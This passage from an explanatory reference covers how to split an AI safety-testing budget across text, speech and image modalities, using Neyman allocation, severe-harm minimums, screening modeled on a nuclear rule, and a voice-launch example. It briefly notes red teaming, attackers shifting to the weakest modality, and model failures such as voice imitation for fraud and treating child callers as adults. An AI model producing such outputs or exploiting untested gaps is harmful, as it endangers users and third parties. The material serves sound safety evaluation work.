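The aim is to estimate total expected harm, the sum of *w* × *p* over all the cells, as precisely as possible. The result of a single test varies with a standard deviation of *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the variance of the estimate is:

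variance = sum of *w*ₕ²*s*ₕ² ÷ *n*ₕ

One more test in a cell reduces this variance by about *w*²*s*² ÷ *n*², and it costs *c*. The reduction per unit of money is therefore:

*w*²*s*² ÷ (*c* × *n*²)

If this figure were higher for speech than for text, the developer could get a better estimate by moving money from text to speech. The best split is the one where no such move helps, which means the figure is the same in every cell. Solving for *n* gives:

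*n*ₕ is proportional to *w*ₕ × *s*ₕ ÷ √*c*ₕ

The number of tests should fall with the square root of the cost per test. If a test costs nine times as much, the developer should run a third as many, rather than a ninth. Standard survey software includes this cost-adjusted formula, as SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* shows.

Here is an invented example with the same budget of 10,000 and the same costs as before:

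| Modality | Weight | Failure rate | Cost per test | *w* × *s* ÷ √*c* | Tests | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 | 1% | 1 | 0.995 | 1,588 | 16% |
| Speech | 4 | 5% | 4 | 0.436 | 696 | 28% |
| Images | 6 | 4% | 9 | 0.392 | 625 | 56% |

Multiplying each figure in the fifth column by its cost and adding the results gives 6.266. Dividing the budget of 10,000 units by 6.266 gives about 1,596, and multiplying each figure in the fifth column by 1,596 gives the number of tests for that row. The plan costs 9,997 units, with 3 left over because of rounding.

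Text gets the most tests because it has the largest weight and its tests are the cheapest. It still gets the least money, because the model rarely fails on text and a moderate sample of these cheap tests is enough to measure how often it does.

Simpler ways of spending the same budget would give these results:

| Way of dividing the budget | Text | Speech | Images | Variance compared with the formula |
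|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1,588 | 696 | 625 | – |
| In proportion to weight | 1,250 | 500 | 750 | 6% higher |
| Same number of tests | 714 | 714 | 714 | 12% higher |
| Same spending | 3,333 | 833 | 370 | 26% higher |

In this example, the formula does only slightly better than running the same number of tests in each form. It is more useful for avoiding a bad split than for finding the best one.

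In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found savings of a similar size with real models. They used a smaller model to predict which questions would be hard for a larger one, then tested more questions from the groups predicted to be harder. On three text benchmarks and one that combined text with pictures, this saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget compared with choosing questions at random. The benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, so the saving on safety tests could be different.

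### Where the formula fails

The formula is designed to measure an average, so it is a poor guide to rare catastrophes and no help with failures nobody has thought of.

Suppose the developer adds a fourth cell to the example, for dangerous biology. This cell has the same weight as text, an expected failure rate of one in a million, and a cost of 100 per test because an expert must judge each answer. Under the formula, it gets one or two tests.

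If the developer thinks a catastrophe deserves a far larger weight and raises it from 10 to a million, the biology tests get 99.9% of the budget. Even that pays for only 100 tests, and 100 clean results can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. The biology tests' share can therefore be almost nothing or almost everything, depending on a weight that nobody knows, and neither split shows that the model is safe.

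A cell that looks perfectly safe gets no tests, because *s* is zero when *p* is zero. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, studied the related problem of finding out whether an update had made a model more or less accurate. An AI judge predicted the result on each question, and people checked some of the predictions. Under Neyman's method, people rarely check a prediction when the judge is confident. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a question correctly, a person will probably never check, even though it could be that only the old version did.

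In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Neyman's method needed more human labels as the judge became more accurate, because it checked the judge's confident predictions even less. Their own method gives every question a minimum chance of being checked, proportional to how much worse the result could be than predicted. They were measuring accuracy, but the same idea suits safety testing. A developer should set the minimum testing for each harm by how bad a surprise would be, not by how likely the surprise seems.

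Other methods also set minimums. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guarantees each group of questions a fixed number of human labels. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to *s*, which cannot exceed 0.5, so the most uncertain group gets at most 1.7 times as many tests, relative to its size, as the safest group.

### A fuller rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal, though several of its steps borrow from published methods:

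1. Screen the modality for new routes to harm.
2. Run a minimum number of native tests for each severe harm that the screen finds plausible.
3. Check that text results carry over before inheriting them.
4. Divide most of the remaining money with the formula.
5. Keep a reserve for open exploration.
6. Limit the release wherever the testing falls short.

The order matters because the formula gets only the money that the minimums, the check and the reserve leave over.

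### Screening for new routes to harm

The screen decides how much of the old evidence is in doubt. Somebody outside the product team should answer five questions in writing:

- Could the modality make a known harm noticeably more likely?
- Could it make a known harm worse?
- Could it cause a kind of harm that the earlier tests didn't cover?
- Could it make a safeguard fail in a new way?
- Could it make an earlier test or grader unreliable?

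If any answer is yes, the developer needs new tests for that harm or safeguard. If every answer is no, it can rely more on old results, but it should publish its reasons.

American nuclear plants have used a similar screen for decades. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), an operator can make some changes to a plant without asking the regulator first, but it needs a licence amendment if a change meets any of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident, the possibility of "an accident of a different type", and certain changes to the methods used in the plant's safety analysis. The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without approval and send the regulator summaries at least every two years.

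An AI developer could copy the nuclear rule's questions and record-keeping, but two other advantages would be harder to copy. Under the nuclear rule, a "yes" answer sends the change to an outside regulator, while the AI screen would send it only to the developer's own testers. Nuclear operators also compare each change with a detailed safety report on the plant, and a five-page system card would be a poor substitute for that report.

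An AI developer should use its last fully tested product as the baseline for each change, rather than copy the nuclear rule on this point. Under that rule, operators compare each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so small increases in risk can add up, as they can with inherited assessments.

The rule can also miss design flaws that nobody has recognised, as its best-known failure shows. The operator of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators in 2010 and 2011 without a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and neither reactor ran again. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* that the operator hadn't needed an amendment, although it had made a minor error in its written evaluation. The leak came from an unrecognised design flaw, so the screening hadn't covered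 it.

Not everyone accepted this. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the NRC's inspector general thought the agency had missed an opportunity to notice the design changes in 2009. A former NRC official said the operator should have asked for an amendment and that the agency would not have approved the design.

A screen can't replace testing, because people can answer its questions honestly and still miss a flaw. An AI developer should therefore spend the budget it reserved for exploratory testing even if every answer on the screen is no.

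In July, NRC (2026) proposed rules that would let reactor operators use calculated accident probabilities to show that a change adds no more than a minimal risk, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. AI developers aren't ready for an equivalent because they can rarely estimate the probability of a severe failure well enough to say whether a new modality has raised it by 5% or 500%.

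### A minimum for severe harms

For each severe harm that the screen flags as plausible, the developer should run a minimum number of native tests, whatever the formula recommends. That minimum depends on what the developer needs to show. About 300 tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1%, but running that many may be impossible when every test needs an expert.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose spending less on AI testing by applying the EU law principle of proportionality. A regulator should require an evaluation only if it provides useful information about the risk, no cheaper evaluation works as well, and the burden isn't clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The proposal came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office.

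In practice, this means starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that might find and exploit flaws in software. Testers could begin with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably can't find and exploit flaws in real life. If the model succeeds, testers can move on to BountyBench, which is closer to an expert's working conditions, or to the larger and more expensive CyberGym.

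This saves money only if the cheap test covers the same route to harm. A biology quiz, for example, could miss the kind of dangerous infographic that OpenAI's expert found.

### A check before inheriting text results

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that developers can often reuse task definitions, scoring methods and evidence about parts of a system that haven't changed. But claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise recommends retesting the affected parts after a material change, such as new tool abilities, instead of relying on the old assessment by default.

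To check text results, the developer should run a paired non-inferiority test, not just look for a significant difference.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares two release rules in a simulation. The simulated upgrade improved results in 31 of 32 groups of 512 tests, but worsened them in the remaining group by slightly more than the permitted limit. A rule that released the upgrade unless it detected harm let it through in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence of acceptable results in every group let it through in only 2.6%. The lenient rule would do better against a larger decline, but a small decline in safety on one kind of harm is easy to overlook when a model gains a voice.

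Small changes after launch need a cheaper check. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, drawn from important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model or its instructions change. For a voice product, the tests could use recorded speech.

### The reserve and the release limits

After funding the minimums and the check, the developer can use the formula to divide most of the remaining budget. It should also keep some money for testers who work without a fixed list of prompts, because the formula can't assign tests to a kind of failure that nobody has listed.

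Nobody knows the ideal size of this reserve. Zhou and colleagues make some of their choices at random, starting at 25% and falling to 2.5% by the hundredth choice. A developer exploring a new modality should reduce its reserve more slowly, because it is looking for questions that nobody has written, whereas Zhou and colleagues know every question in advance. About 10% to 20% of the budget seems a reasonable start, and the Good-Turing estimate can help the developer decide when to stop.

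The developer should not treat exploratory testing that finds no problems as proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. Ahmad and colleagues suggest automating routine attacks so that people can spend their time where it is most valuable.

Finally, each gap in testing should limit the release. If nobody has tested custom voices, the product should launch without them. OpenAI held back tools from GPT-Live for a similar reason. As the Grok case showed, capping user numbers isn't enough when the victims don't use the product.

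### Example: a voice launch

Suppose a company has a well-tested text model and wants to add live spoken conversation in one preset voice. It has 10,000 units to spend. A synthetic spoken prompt costs 4 units, and a recording of a real person costs 8.

The answer to several of the screening questions is yes. The fraudster could use the product for phone calls, and the model might imitate a caller's voice. Children may use it before they can type well, and someone in distress may reveal more by tone than by words. A grader that reads only transcripts would miss some of this. But a voice probably adds little to the model's ability to explain virology, so the company reuses its earlier biology assessment and publishes the reason.

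The company divides its budget like this:

| Part of the plan | Tests | Cost per test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: self-harm, child callers and voice imitation, 100 each | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Check: spoken versions of existing text prompts | 620 | 4 | 2,480 |
| Formula: noise and interruptions | 203 | 8 | 1,624 |
| Formula: languages other than English | 264 | 4 | 1,056 |
| Formula: private information said aloud | 235 | 4 | 940 |
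| Reserve: open exploration | – | – | 1,500 |

The part of the budget divided by formula uses invented weights of 5 for noise, 3 for other languages and 2 for private information, with expected failure rates of 4%, 10% and 20% respectively. If a skilled tester costs 30 units an hour, the reserve pays for 50 hours.

The 620 spoken prompts are enough for a two-point margin if about 95% of replies are safe in both speech and text. Suppose 14 prompts fail only in speech and 11 fail only in text. Speech looks about half a point worse, and allowing for chance it could be about 1.8 points worse. That is within the margin, so the company can inherit its text results for plainly harmful requests. If 17 prompts had failed only in speech and 8 only in text, speech could have been 2.8 points worse, and the company would need more tests or better safeguards.

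Now suppose the model passes all 100 self-harm tests but treats nine of the 100 child callers as adults. Its failure rate on self-harm could still be as high as 3%, which is too high for a product with millions of users. The company could open the product to a small group of adults, offer crisis support during calls, and extend the test with recordings from people who agree to share them. It should keep children out until it has fixed the model's mistakes about age and tested the fix.

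It should also launch without custom voices or phone calls, since it has tested neither. These limits would make the fraud much harder, because the fraudster needs to sound like the clerk's manager and call the clerk.

After launch, the company would still need to follow consenting users to check for emotional reliance.

### Are the inputs just guesses?

To use the formula, the developer has to estimate failure rates before measuring them, but moderate errors in these estimates do little damage. In the earlier example, if the developer expected speech to fail 1% of the time and the real rate was 5%, it would run 374 speech tests instead of 696, and the variance would be only 13% higher than with the correct rate.

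The developer can also improve its guesses during testing. *Position* (2025) describes a two-step method that runs a small sample in every cell, measures how much the results vary, and then uses the formula to divide the rest of the budget. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the split continually as results arrive. Both methods need a minimum number of tests in every cell, because a lucky run of early passes could otherwise end testing there too soon.

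Tests can't determine the right weights, because severity is a matter of judgement. But changing the weights also has a fairly small effect on the formula's results. Doubling the weight of images in the example raises the number of image tests from 625 to 800. The company should publish its weights so that others can check whether a different judgement would change the plan.

### What if attackers adapt?

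Attackers will move to the weakest modality, regardless of how much it was used in the past. If that is speech, a precise average over all three modalities won't help much.

A developer that worries mainly about attackers needs to measure each form's failure rate with equal precision, so it should ignore the weights and make the number of tests proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). In the example, that gives about 180 tests for text, 870 for speech and 700 for images. Text would lose nearly nine-tenths of its tests, because few tests are needed to measure its low failure rate to within a point or so.

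Neither version of the formula shows what a determined attacker could achieve. To find out, the developer needs skilled people, paid from the minimum and the reserve. It also needs some money left to test fixes after launch, and it should avoid publishing details that would reveal to attackers exactly where it tested least.

### Can different harms share one scale?

Giving each cell a single weight implies that wrongly refusing some number of recipe requests is as bad as producing one fake sexual image. Many people would reject any such number, and statistical methods can't determine one.

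The proposed rule avoids most of these comparisons. The developer sets the minimum for each severe harm separately and can use the formula within one kind of harm, for example to divide fraud tests among text, speech and images. Some comparisons remain, because money spent on fraud tests can't also pay for tests of emotional reliance. Mougan and colleagues accept that weighing an evaluation's value against its burden takes judgement as well as science. People who could be harmed should have a say in that judgement, because the company's staff may not notice what matters to those people.

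### Can small developers afford this?

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may struggle to run external red teaming at scale. Mougan and colleagues would take a developer's size into account when judging whether an evaluation is too burdensome.

That is reasonable for routine measurement, where a small company can accept a less precise result. It is harder to defend for the severe-harm minimums, because a fake sexual image does the same damage whether a large or a small company made the generator. A small developer can instead save money by starting with cheap tests, sharing native test sets with other companies, and reusing the model supplier's results for parts it hasn't changed. If it still can't afford the minimum for a feature, it can leave the feature out.

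Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are less able to do this. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw a feature quickly, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody can effectively recall a model's weights after release. Users can also remove built-in limits. An open-weight developer therefore can't rely on the last step of the rule and has to finish more testing before release.
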